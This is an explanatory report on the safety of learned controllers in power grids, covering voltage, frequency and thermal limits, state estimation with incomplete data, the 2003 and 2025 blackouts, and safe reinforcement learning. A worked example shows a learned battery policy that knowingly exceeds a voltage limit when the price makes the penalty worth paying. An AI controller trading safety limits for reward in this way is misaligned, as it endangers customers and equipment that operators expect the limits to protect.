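# Safety of learned controllers in energy systems when information is incomplete

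## What limits must an energy control system respect, and where does learning enter?

An electricity grid connects generators, lines, transformers and consumers into one circuit. The circuit stores almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second, and every line has to carry whatever current results. The control systems that manage this range from small devices that open a switch to software that schedules power stations for the next day. Gas and heat networks pose similar problems, with pressure and temperature in place of voltage, but electricity is the main example here.

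An electricity grid has a transmission network, which moves bulk power over long distances at high voltage, and a lower-voltage distribution network, which supplies homes and businesses. A growing share of the software in both consists of learned components, whose behaviour developers fitted to data or simulation instead of writing it as rules. How much a learned component matters for safety depends on which physical limits it can affect and how directly.

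### The operating limits

An operating limit is a bound on a physical quantity that the system must not cross. Three quantities matter most.

Voltage is the electrical pressure at a bus, a connection point in the network. Engineers usually state it "per unit" (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 p.u. is 5% above nominal. A common band is 5% either side of nominal, as in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report on transmission and distribution (T&D) for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. When voltage is too low, motors draw more current and may stall, which lowers it further, and in the worst case voltage collapses across a whole region. High voltage damages insulation and electronics, and generators disconnect to prevent damage. Voltage also varies locally, so one street can be at 1.06 p.u. while the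 next is within the band.

Frequency, by contrast, is practically the same across an entire interconnected grid, at 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. It falls when consumption exceeds generation, because the spinning generators make up the difference from their momentum and slow down. Stewart and colleagues give 59.8 to 60.2 Hz as a typical range and warn that a model has to treat a drop of 0.2 Hz as a major event, not as noise. At around 59.5 Hz in much of North America, automatic relays begin cutting off blocks of customers, because if frequency kept falling, large turbines would disconnect to avoid damage, which would make the shortage worse.

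The third limit is thermal loading. Current heats a power line, making it lengthen and sag, and a sagging line can touch a tree and short-circuit. In a transformer, the heat ages the insulation. Each line and transformer therefore has a rating, from a few megawatts for a small distribution feeder to over a thousand for a large transmission line. Operators track loading as a percentage of this rating.

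Some of these bounds leave time for a correction. A line heats up over minutes, so operators often give it an emergency rating, perhaps 10 or 20% above the continuous one, which it may carry for 15 minutes or longer. A bus at 1.06 p.u. breaches a 5% band, but usually nothing disconnects. At about 1.1 p.u. many solar inverters (the electronics that connect panels to the grid) switch off after a second or two, and at 1.2 p.u. within a fraction of a second. A short circuit, with many times the normal current, makes a breaker open in about a tenth of a second. An automatic controller can therefore reverse an action that overloads a line by 5%, but if its action trips a generator, it must then operate the grid without that generator.

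The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how overvoltage can cascade. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, found that several interacting factors led to fast voltage increases and cascading disconnections of generators. An earlier factual account, as summarised by Power Peak Digest, describes sudden losses of more than 2.5 GW of wind and solar generation and voltages above 435 kV on the 400 kV network, or nearly 1.09 p.u. Generators that disconnect can no longer help hold voltage down, and lightly loaded lines push it up further, so each loss made the next more likely. According to Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds and disconnected all the load in both countries, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. That was too little time for an operator to work through even one decision. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the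 blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) describes it as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

### Who acts, and how fast

Four layers of control divide the work by time scale. The times below are rough, and grids differ.

| Layer | Time scale | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds to seconds | Open breakers when a local measurement passes a set threshold |
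| Local controllers | Under a second to minutes | Adjust a generator's output to frequency, or an inverter or transformer to voltage |
| Control room | Seconds to an hour | Rebalances generation, reroutes power, relieves overloaded lines |
| Scheduling | Hours to days | Decides which plants run and how much reserve to hold |

The slower layers set targets for the faster ones. Scheduling determines that a plant will be running at noon, the control room sets its target output, and the plant's own controller automatically varies the output around that target. Control-room software relies on state estimation, which uses incomplete measurements to estimate the condition of the whole grid. Relays mostly act on local measurements.

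Relays provide only partial protection against the occasional errors of a higher-level optimiser. A relay protects a piece of equipment by disconnecting it, but it does not protect the people whom that equipment was supplying. In Spain and Portugal, the failure spread through disconnection.

### The N-1 rule

Lines and generators fail without warning, so the N-1 rule requires a system with N elements to remain within its limits after losing any one of them.

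Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 160 MW into a town, so each runs at 80% of its rating. If one fails, the other has to carry all 160 MW, overheats and disconnects, and the town loses power. To satisfy N-1, the operator must hold the total to 100 MW, or to a little more if the surviving line has an emergency rating and there is time to start a generator in the town. A good part of the network's capacity is therefore left idle by design, and an optimiser that considers only present costs will tend to use it.

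EU law refers to some of these limits. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a transmission system is in its "normal state" only if, among other conditions, voltages and power flows are within their security limits and frequency meets separate criteria.

N-1 has a gap because it covers only single failures. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, concluded that the combined circumstances behind the 2025 blackout went far beyond the N-1 criterion. The operator has an interest in that conclusion, since it implies that the system met the standard beforehand. But the gap applies to other systems too, because a hundred solar plants with the same voltage threshold fail together, as would a hundred batteries running the same learned software.

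### The task as an optimisation

Within these limits, operators want the cheapest way to run the system. Engineers write this as a constrained optimisation, known as optimal power flow:

minimise C(u)

subject to

- g(x, u, d) = 0
- 0.95 ≤ Vᵢ ≤ 1.05 for every bus i
- |Sₗ| ≤ Sₗᵐᵃˣ for every line l
- uᵐⁱⁿ ≤ u ≤ uᵐᵃˣ

Here u is what the operator can set, such as the output of each generator, and C is the cost of those settings. The vector d contains what the operator cannot set, mainly demand, wind and sunshine. The vector x contains the voltages and their angles, Vᵢ is the voltage at bus i in p.u., and Sₗ is the power on line l. The last condition keeps each device within its capacity.

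The line g = 0 stands for the power flow equations, which express the physics. At every bus, the power that generators put in, less what consumers take out, must equal what leaves along the lines. For real power this reads

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σₖ Vₖ (Gᵢₖ cos θᵢₖ + Bᵢₖ sin θᵢₖ),

where Pᵢ is the net power put in at bus i, the sum runs over the buses k, θᵢₖ is the difference in voltage angle between buses i and k, and G and B describe the lines between them. A second set of equations of the same form covers reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth without doing work but strongly affects voltage.

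These equations couple every bus to its neighbours, so an action that corrects the voltage in one place can disrupt it in another. They also multiply voltages together and include sines and cosines, which makes the problem hard to solve quickly. The popular "DC" approximation makes the equations linear by assuming that all voltages are at their nominal value. It gives quick estimates of line loading, but it cannot be used to check a voltage limit.

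Adding the N-1 rule turns this into security-constrained optimal power flow. The conditions must hold for the intact network and after the loss of any single element, so a grid with a thousand elements needs about a thousand more copies of the equations. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's load, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that the calculation takes so long that it has to limit how much it studies in real time. A learned approximation is appealing because it could make the calculation faster.

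The formulation does not include frequency because it describes a steady state, in which generation and consumption already balance. The faster layers keep generation and consumption balanced between one solution and the next.

### A battery that learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. As an example, a battery sits at the far end of a distribution feeder, the line that serves a neighbourhood. It can charge or discharge at up to 0.5 MW, and its owner wants to buy power cheaply and sell it at a profit. In this example, each megawatt flowing back from the neighbourhood towards the substation raises the voltage at the battery by 0.05 p.u. At noon the rooftop panels send back 0.9 MW, so the voltage is 1.045 p.u. If the battery discharges at full power, the flow rises to 1.4 MW and the voltage to 1.07 p.u., which is over the limit. If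 it charges at full power, the voltage falls to 1.02 p.u.

The *state* is everything that determines what happens next, including the voltage at every bus on the feeder, the demand and solar output of every house, and the charge in the battery. The *observation* is the part of the state that the controller receives, perhaps just the battery's voltage and charge, the price, and the time of day. The controller's *action* is a charging or discharging power between −0.5 and 0.5 MW. The *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions, and in most recent research it is a neural network.

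The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Here, the reward for each quarter of an hour is the money from selling power, minus $20 if the voltage exceeded 1.05 p.u. Training runs the policy through thousands of simulated days and adjusts the neural network to make actions that led to high total rewards more likely. The goal is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is slightly below one, so later rewards count slightly less.

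In this example, exceeding the limit incurs a penalty but is not forbidden. With power at $80 per megawatt-hour, a quarter-hour of full discharge earns $10 and incurs a $20 penalty, so the policy learns to hold back. At $300, the same discharge earns $37.50, or $17.50 after the penalty, whereas staying just inside the limit, at 0.1 MW, would earn $7.50. A policy that has learned its task well will therefore cross the limit. The optimisation in the previous section would not allow this, whatever the price of power.

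### What learned components are allowed to do

Stewart and colleagues sort grid AI by task into detection, prediction, optimisation and control, and business uses. For safety, it is more useful to sort it by what comes between the software's output and the equipment.

Learning can enter a control system as a *forecast*. The model outputs a number, such as tomorrow's demand, which scheduling software or a person then uses. This is now ordinary practice. ERCOT forecasts the charge of the batteries on its system and the consumption of large flexible loads from two hours to a week ahead. It averages seven conventional machine-learning models and adds a neural network for some extreme weather. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work. A bad forecast can leave a system short of reserves,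 but the other control layers have hours to detect the error.

An *adviser* recommends something to a person, who decides. Many of the advisers in use or on trial are not yet involved in running the live grid. Stewart and colleagues describe a pilot at California's system operator in which an assistant reads outage reports and relates them to grid data. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, already uses a tool to check applications from new power plants, according to Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (an RTO is a regional grid operator). Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, says, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". But the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to advise operators in real time, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

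The third role is to *approximate an optimisation*. A neural network trained on many solved cases of optimal power flow can produce an answer for a new case much faster than a conventional solver. Stewart and colleagues report that researchers have developed such networks, and describe hybrids that check the network's proposal against a physics-based model before anyone uses it. With this check, a poor approximation wastes time instead of introducing errors into the dispatch. ERCOT lists a faster security-constrained calculation as a potential use of machine learning, not a current one.

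Finally, a learned component can *act directly*, like the battery above. Stewart and colleagues say only that deep RL "has been studied" for balancing generation, dispatching batteries and switching lines, and that operators are still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation. The one notable closed-loop success they cite is the utility Entergy Louisiana, whose system reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. This does not show that a learned policy can hold voltages within limits. Much of the described benefit comes from predicting which transformers are about to fail and replacing them, and the report does not separate the learned part from the conventional automation that reroutes power.

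The same report's catalogue of commercial products, as of July 2025, suggests a more direct role for AI in control. It lists one product for autonomous grid control and several platforms in which AI dispatches batteries and other small resources. These listings don't prove that utilities let the products run unsupervised. Still, direct control by AI will probably spread first among small devices at the edge of the network. The meter maker Itron, for example, is adding processors that can run AI models to a platform with more than 13 million connected devices, and possible uses include voltage optimisation.

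Stewart and colleagues also ranked applications by how much harm would follow if someone fed them false data or tampered with the model. Predictive maintenance ranked lowest and autonomous grid control highest, since false data could, for instance, cause the grid to separate needlessly. The ranking is based on the judgement of four specialists working from a list of security weaknesses, not on accident records, and they caution that severity depends on the installation. They rated the consequences of *not* having autonomous control as moderate, because they expect growing complexity to exceed what human operators can manage.

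As of late 2026, forecasting is routine and advice is in partial use. Fast approximations and direct control are mostly still in research and simulation, apart from a few field deployments. Wilden reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Direct control faces a further obstacle because a policy cannot learn by trial and error on a live grid and has to learn in a simulator instead. Stewart and colleagues note that inaccuracies in simulated data can add up to margins of around 10%. They don't specify of which quantity, but voltage may vary by only 5% in either direction.

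## What can grid controllers not see, and how is the gap filled?

Once a learned controller is running, it depends on measurements of the real network, and those measurements have gaps. Grid operators had this problem long before learned controllers arrived, and they fill the gaps with state estimation, which relies on a network model. The estimates are usually good enough to run a grid, but they can be wrong without any outward sign, and a controller that uses them will then respond to incorrect voltages.

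### Five kinds of missing information

The simplest gap is a bus without a meter. The battery in the earlier example measures its own voltage, but a house halfway along the feeder may have no voltage meter.

Where a meter exists, its readings contain noise. *Enhancement of Distribution System State Estimation Using Pruned Physics-Aware Neural Networks* (2021) assumes a maximum magnitude error of 1% for a phasor measurement unit, a precise sensor that timestamps its readings so that operators can compare distant sites. One percent is a lot for voltage, because a reading of 1.045 p.u. could come from a true voltage anywhere between about 1.035 and 1.055 p.u., and the upper end of that range is over the limit.

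Readings also arrive late. In the same paper, household smart meters supply consumption data about every 15 minutes. If a cloud clears and the panels on the battery's feeder send back another 0.3 MW, the voltage at the battery rises by 0.015 p.u. within a minute or so, but the newest smart-meter data may still date from before the cloud cleared. *Distributed Dynamic State-Input Estimation for Power Networks of Microgrids* (2021) calls such slow updates incompatible with software that tracks fast changes.

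The network model may contain wrong parameters, such as a cable's resistance or a line's rating. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the 2003 North American blackout began, calculated many of its summer emergency ratings on the assumption that a wind of 1.9 metres per second would cool the lines. On the afternoon of the blackout, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the wind at some places near Akron was between 0 and 0.6 metres per second. In air that still, a line runs hotter than its rating assumes. (This did not bring the lines down that day. Overgrown trees did.)

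Finally, the model may have a switch in the wrong position. If it shows an open switch as closed, it includes a line that carries no power in the real grid. This error can change the route of the calculated flows entirely, whereas a resistance that is 10% off shifts them only a little.

### Two networks, two levels of visibility

Transmission networks are heavily metered. Lines usually have meters at both ends, so operators can check one reading against the other. In 2003, North American control centres already exchanged real-time data every 2 to 4 seconds. *A Survey on State Estimation Techniques and Challenges in Smart Distribution Systems* (2018) contrasts the "high level of data redundancy" in transmission with distribution networks, which generally have fewer measurements than unknowns and can lose even those measurements when a communication link fails.

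A distribution network has so many connection points that equipping them all with fast sensors is impractical. The review *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021) concludes that operators cannot determine the state of a distribution grid from the available readings, whichever measurement system they use, without adding estimates based on past consumption. Smart meters have helped, but mostly by showing what has already happened. The 2021 paper on neural networks puts the maximum error of smart meters at 2% of power, and that of estimates from past data at up to 50%. For a street that normally draws 0.4 MW, a meter reading would be accurate to within 0.008 MW, while an estimate could be off by 0.2 MW.

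### How state estimation works

State estimation starts from an equation that relates the readings to the condition of the grid:

z = h(x) + e

The vector z holds the readings. The state x consists of the voltage and angle at every bus except the reference bus, so a network of n buses has 2(n − 1) unknowns, as *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) sets out. For example, a feeder with 100 buses has 198 unknowns. The function h uses the power flow equations to calculate the readings that perfect meters would show in state x, and e is the error in each reading.

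All five gaps have a place here. An unmeasured bus means an entry missing from z, noise is e, and delay means that z belongs to an earlier x. Wrong parameters and wrong switch positions make h itself wrong. The standard method, weighted least squares, allows explicitly only for e. It looks for the state that minimises

J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the typical size (standard deviation) of the error in reading i. A precise meter has a small σ, so the estimate has to fit its reading closely. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the minimum is also the most likely state.

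Because h is nonlinear, the software starts with a guess, such as 1.0 p.u. everywhere. It replaces h with a linear approximation around that guess, solves the resulting linear problem, and repeats from the new answer until the estimate barely changes. The approximation is a matrix H, whose entries give how much each reading changes when each unknown changes.

This has a single solution only if H has full column rank, meaning that every change in the state would alter at least one reading. The network is then *observable*. If some non-zero change c gives Hc = 0, the meters show the same values before and after it, so no calculation can recover the difference. Full rank requires at least as many readings as unknowns. The placement of the meters also matters, since ten meters on one bus give no information about the next street.

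A bus with no customers and no generators injects exactly zero power, so operators can treat that value as a perfect reading. They fill the other gaps with *pseudo-measurements*, which are typical values from billing data or load profiles. Operators give these a large σ because they are rough. *Gradient-Based Multi-Area Distribution System State Estimation* (2019) shows that a pseudo-measurement at every node makes a network fully observable, and states that this assumes no new information.

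### A worked example

Take a feeder with two streets, one halfway along and one at the far end. At noon, solar panels send x₁ MW back to the substation from the near street and x₂ MW from the far street. The substation holds its own voltage at 1.00 p.u. Power from the near street crosses only half the cable, so it raises the far-end voltage half as much:

V = 1 + 0.025x₁ + 0.05x₂

To keep the arithmetic short, the two powers serve as the unknowns, since the voltages follow from them.

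The only meter is at the substation, where it measures the total power from the two streets, x₁ + x₂, as 1.3 MW. One reading can't determine two unknowns, so the feeder is unobservable. The meter would give the same reading whether all the power came from the near street, with a far-end voltage of 1.033 p.u., or from the far street, with a far-end voltage of 1.065 p.u.

So the operator adds a pseudo-measurement for each street: 0.5 MW, the usual value on a sunny noon, with σ = 0.2 MW. The substation meter has σ = 0.01 MW. The software now minimises

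(1.3 − x₁ − x₂)²/0.01² + (0.5 − x₁)²/0.2² + (0.5 − x₂)²/0.2²

The meter reading has 400 times the weight of either typical value, so the estimated total stays very close to 1.3 MW. The typical values add up to only 1.0 MW, and nothing indicates where the other 0.3 MW comes from. The estimate therefore splits the 0.3 MW evenly between the streets, which gives 0.65 MW per street and a far-end voltage of 1.049 p.u.

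But suppose households in the far street have recently installed more panels, so the true values are 0.4 and 0.9 MW. The true voltage is then 1.055 p.u., above the limit. The table also shows what happens if the operator installs one voltmeter (σ = 0.002 p.u.) at the far end and it reads 1.055 p.u.

| | True value | Estimate, substation meter only | Estimate, with voltmeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near street (MW) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
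| Far street (MW) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Far-end voltage (p.u.) | 1.055 | 1.049 | 1.053 |

One well-placed sensor is enough to reveal the violation. Without that sensor, a controller that set the feeder's voltage from the estimate would not lower the voltage when it should.

The values of σ imply that the first estimate of the far-end voltage, 1.049 p.u., had a standard error of about 0.0036 p.u., so there was more than one chance in three that the true voltage was over 1.05. A controller that receives only the number 1.049 has no information about this risk. A belief would preserve that information because it keeps the whole probability distribution.

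Even the standard error is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold. The usual assumption is that pseudo-measurements are right on average, which stopped being true in the far street when the new panels went up. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025) criticises conventional methods for the cruder practice of treating pseudo-measurements as exact predictions, when they are statistical estimates from limited samples. Raising σ to express more doubt can make the calculation numerically unstable if σ becomes very large.

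These problems also affect controllers that rely on the estimates. *Optimal Power Flow with State Estimation In the Loop for Distribution Networks* (2020) connects an estimator to an algorithm that adjusts the grid, and assumes that pseudo-measurements at all nodes make the grid fully observable. It describes distribution estimators as accurate "under nominal operating conditions". A street whose solar output has nearly doubled is outside the nominal conditions that its load profile assumes.

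### Errors that pass the test

Estimators check for bad data. After finding the best estimate x̂, the software calculates the residuals, the differences between the readings and the values that x̂ implies. If the readings and the model agree, the residuals should be about as large as expected from the σ values, and J(x̂) should be small. With m readings and n unknowns, the usual limit for J comes from a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. If J is above the limit, the software typically drops the reading whose residual is largest relative to its expected size and solves again.

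In the example without the voltmeter, m − n = 1, and the limit is 3.84 if the operator accepts a 5% rate of false alarms. J is 1.12, so the wrong estimate passes. The substation meter could have shown anything from about 0.45 to 1.55 MW without failing the test, because its reading can be compared only with two rough guesses.

A better threshold would not fix this. Write W for the diagonal matrix with entries 1/σᵢ². In the linear case the estimate is

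x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Now add to the readings an error of the form Hc, which is exactly how the readings would change if the state changed by c. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

These are the original residuals, so J is unchanged even though the estimate has moved by c, however large c is. The same is true in the nonlinear case. A grid in state x + c would produce exactly the readings h(x + c) + e, so no test that uses only the readings and the model can distinguish it from the actual grid. This holds whether the error is accidental or deliberate.

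The two streets contain such an error. The typical value was 0.1 MW too high for the near street and 0.4 MW too low for the far one. This splits into two parts:

(+0.1, −0.4) = (+0.25, −0.25) + (−0.15, −0.15)

The first part has the form Hc. Moving 0.25 MW from one street to the other leaves the substation total unchanged, so this error goes entirely into the estimate and does not change the residuals. Only the remaining −0.15 MW per street can affect the test, and it is less than one σ.

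An error in the network model can go undetected in a similar way. Suppose the outer half of the cable has 20% more resistance than in the model, so the far-end voltage is actually 1.06 p.u. An estimator that uses only the substation meter and the voltmeter matches both readings exactly by attributing 1.08 MW to the far street instead of 0.9 MW. Because there are two readings and two unknowns, no measurement is left to check the result.

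On a well-measured transmission grid, an error of the form Hc usually requires several meters to be wrong in mutually consistent ways, which independent faults rarely cause. On a distribution feeder, where estimates rely more on guesswork, an outdated load profile may be enough to cause such an error, so the test is weaker there.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

During the 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, the check on bad data worked, but operators were left without an estimate of the grid's state for most of the afternoon.

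The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw reliability for several utilities, including FirstEnergy. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes and supplied results to a second program, which tested whether the grid could survive the next failure, as the N-1 rule requires. At about 12:15, the estimator produced a solution with too large a mismatch. An analyst traced the problem to an Indiana line that was out of service. The model still showed it as in service because nobody had yet linked its status to the model automatically. The analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00, but had turned off the five-minute trigger while troubleshooting and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

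MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator failed again because the model had the wrong status for another line, Stuart-Atlanta. That line had hit a tree at 14:02, and its status wasn't linked to MISO's model either. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and the engineer kept trying to solve the wrong network until about 15:29. The estimator did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The Task Force found that losing Stuart-Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's system. The loss mattered to the blackout only because a wrong switch position in the model stopped the estimator from working.

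FirstEnergy, meanwhile, had accurate measurements, but its operators did not know they needed to check them. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The main server failed at 14:41, and the stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds, and paper charts kept scrolling but drew a flat line at the last valid value. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms stayed frozen. Data collection mostly kept working, and the system continued to send correct data to MISO and to a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP).

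The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 14:32 AEP called to report that a shared line had tripped and reclosed, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because nothing on the local system confirmed it. Three 345 kV lines then hit trees, tripped and stayed out of service, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so loading alone would not have indicated the first outage. FirstEnergy's operators did not know that the first line was out, or that from 15:05 their system no longer met the N-1 rule and needed immediate action. FirstEnergy did not routinely run the analysis that would have revealed this. MISO did, but its estimator was not working.

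The Task Force identified four causes: inadequate understanding of the system, awareness of its condition, tree trimming, and diagnostic support from MISO. None involves a learned component. FirstEnergy's control software was a conventional product in service since 1995.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The 2025 blackout was much faster. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a slide summary of the final report, lists three major losses of generation within 20 seconds: 355 MW around Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW around Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. A state estimator on a five-minute cycle would most likely not have run in that time.

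Much of what is known about missing data in the Spain and Portugal blackout of 28 April 2025 concerns the later investigation rather than what operators lacked at the time. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025'* (2026) quotes the report's passages on these gaps. Plant owners could not supply fault records for some generators that tripped before the blackout, so the panel could not establish why they had tripped. Clocks at different sites did not agree closely enough to determine the exact order of events, and some trips may be missing from the panel's list.

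ECO News reports that Portuguese and French data arrived on time and that the difficulty was with third parties in Spain. By the interim report in October 2025, the panel had spent five months collecting information and made about 150 formal requests, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). "Some data simply doesn't exist," said Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, referring above all to small units such as rooftop solar.

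Even the best sensors left doubt about whether high voltage caused the first plant near Badajoz to trip or followed from the trip. The 400 kV grid was recorded at 435.4 kV when the plant tripped, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports the panel's caution that the loss of the plant may already have affected that figure. A phasor measurement unit calculates each value from a short stretch of the waveform, so a reading at the moment of a trip can mix the voltages before and after it.

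The transmission operator did lack some data in real time. The final report states that parts of the system were "not fully observable" to it, so the panel had to estimate how much power some disconnections had removed. For generators below 1 MW, ENTSO-E's slides give only an estimated loss and trip reports from one inverter company. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) notes that the relay that disconnects a plant may be on the far side of a transformer from the transmission grid, where the voltage can be higher relative to its limit. Readings from the 400 kV side then do not show how close the plant is to tripping. In some cases, the voltage at the connection point was also unavailable.

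It is still unclear how well the control room's software worked. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. It warns that rapid switching can outpace analysis tools, which typically run every 5 or 10 minutes. It also says the public reports do not document which tools the Spanish operator had or how they performed. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, which paid for the review, have an interest in a finding that points towards the grid operator.

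As far as the official reports show, no learned controller caused either blackout. ENTSO-E's root-cause tree for 2025 lists ordinary engineering problems: the permitted voltage was close to the voltage at which plants disconnect, renewable plants kept their reactive power at a fixed ratio regardless of voltage, conventional plants gave too little voltage support, and staff had to switch reactors (coils that lower voltage) by hand. Some early trips remain unexplained because fault records are missing, but nothing in the findings suggests that learned software was involved.

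## Why is a learned controller hard to guarantee even with full information?

A learned controller would be hard to guarantee even if every bus had a perfect meter and every reading arrived instantly. Operators would no longer need state estimation, and the controller could act on the true voltages. But it would still tend to run the grid close to its limits, its training would still optimise average performance on data with few emergencies, and testing could still hardly show that its failures are rare enough. Conventional controllers share some of these problems, so it matters which of them come from learning.

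### Close to the limit

At noon, the battery in the earlier example earns more with every extra kilowatt it sells until the voltage reaches the limit of 1.05 p.u., so the most profitable setting allowed is exactly at that limit. Optimal solutions often lie at a limit, because stopping short of every limit usually means giving up some profit.

Suppose a learned controller picks a set point of 1.049 p.u. and its voltage prediction is 0.003 p.u. too low. The real voltage is then 1.052 p.u., which violates the 1.05 p.u. limit. The same error at a set point of 1.03 p.u. would not cause a violation. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.003 p.u., the voltage exceeds the limit 37% of the time when the controller aims for 1.049 p.u., compared with less than once in ten billion times when it aims for 1.03 p.u.

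Conventional optimisers also aim for the limit, but they enforce each limit explicitly in their network model, so the remaining error comes mainly from that model. A learned approximation adds its own error. According to *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit for training and comparing such approximations, their solutions are often infeasible, meaning they break a limit or the power flow equations. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, trained four models with a penalty for violations on a 500-bus grid, and every prediction they evaluated was infeasible. An infeasible prediction isn't always dangerous, since even a small mismatch in the power balance makes a solution infeasible.

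The obvious remedy is a safety margin. *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) derives one from bounds on the errors. The largest error, about 0.01 p.u., came from treating the power flow equations as linear. It enters the formula twice, so each voltage limit moved inwards by about 0.02 p.u. The neural network's approximation error was only 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. With the tighter limits, the voltages never crossed the original limits in the experiments, and the optimization problem stayed solvable in every load and solar scenario tested.

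This result shows that the learned part need not be the main source of error. But to keep the margin, the battery would have to aim for 1.03 p.u., so at noon it would have to charge at 0.3 MW instead of selling 0.1 MW. The margin also works only where the error bound holds, and that bound was estimated numerically in the experiments.

### Averages and hard limits

RL maximises expected reward, so it trades violations off against money, which is why the battery crossed the limit when power cost $300 per megawatt-hour. Constrained RL instead caps expected violations, so a high price can no longer justify exceeding the cap. But because the cap applies to an average, a cap of 0.1 violations a day allows 99 days with none followed by ten on the hundredth. If those ten are consecutive quarter-hours, the feeder spends two and a half hours over its limit.

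Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, set out the difference formally. An instantaneous constraint has to hold at every step t:

h(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ 0

Here s is the state, a is the action, and h is positive when the system is over its limit. A cumulative constraint only bounds an expected sum:

E[Σₜ γᵗ h(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] ≤ ε

The second condition is weaker in several ways. The expectation E averages over good and bad days. The discount factor γ makes later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99 and 96 quarter-hours in a day, a violation in the last quarter-hour has less than 40% of the weight of the same violation in the first. The sum also treats many small violations like one large one. If h measures how far the voltage is above 1.05 p.u., then 150 steps at 1.051 p.u. add up, before discounting, to the same total as a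 single step at 1.20 p.u. The small violations are a nuisance, but a voltage of 1.20 p.u. makes solar inverters disconnect within a fraction of a second.

Su and colleagues write that a cumulative constraint suits some purposes, such as storage and load scheduling, and voltage or line limits that allow brief exceedances. But they add that most constraints in power systems have to hold at every instant. They also note that penalties and the common Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty during training, encourage compliance without guaranteeing it.

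The gap between the average episode and the worst ones depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this gap with simulated robots. Each episode had a safety budget of 25, and they compared the mean cost over all episodes with the mean over the worst tenth. For five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, the mean cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the overall mean was enough to show that they were unsafe. The exception was constrained policy optimisation, whose mean cost was 19, within the budget, but whose worst tenth averaged 139. It also barely performed its task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the best policies.

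On the navigation task that Tetteh and Fleming studied most closely, stricter constraints drove the return towards zero before the worst episodes came within budget. But on simulated running tasks, several methods kept even the worst tenth of episodes within budget and still earned a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results depend on how often an episode can be both safe and productive. None of the tasks involves a grid, so the ratios do not carry over, but a grid controller's mean violation rate could also hide much worse violations in some episodes. *PGLearn* recommends reporting the maximum violation and the share of constraints violated alongside the average.

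### Rare emergencies and a changing grid

Well-run grids have few emergencies, so their data contain few as well. Simulating failures can still produce few extreme cases. *GENCO* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts grid voltages and tests it on cases with two elements out of service at once. In those cases, only 121 of 17,424,000 bus voltages, or one in 144,000, were outside 0.9 to 1.1 p.u. Training that reduces the average error puts little weight on such rare cases.

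GENCO still predicted them roughly correctly, with errors below 0.015 p.u. even outside the normal range and no extra training on violations. Scarce data therefore does not necessarily make predictions inaccurate, although 0.015 p.u. is five times the error that caused the violation in the example above. Choosing an action is harder than making a prediction, and a policy also encounters fewer emergencies to learn from as it improves during training.

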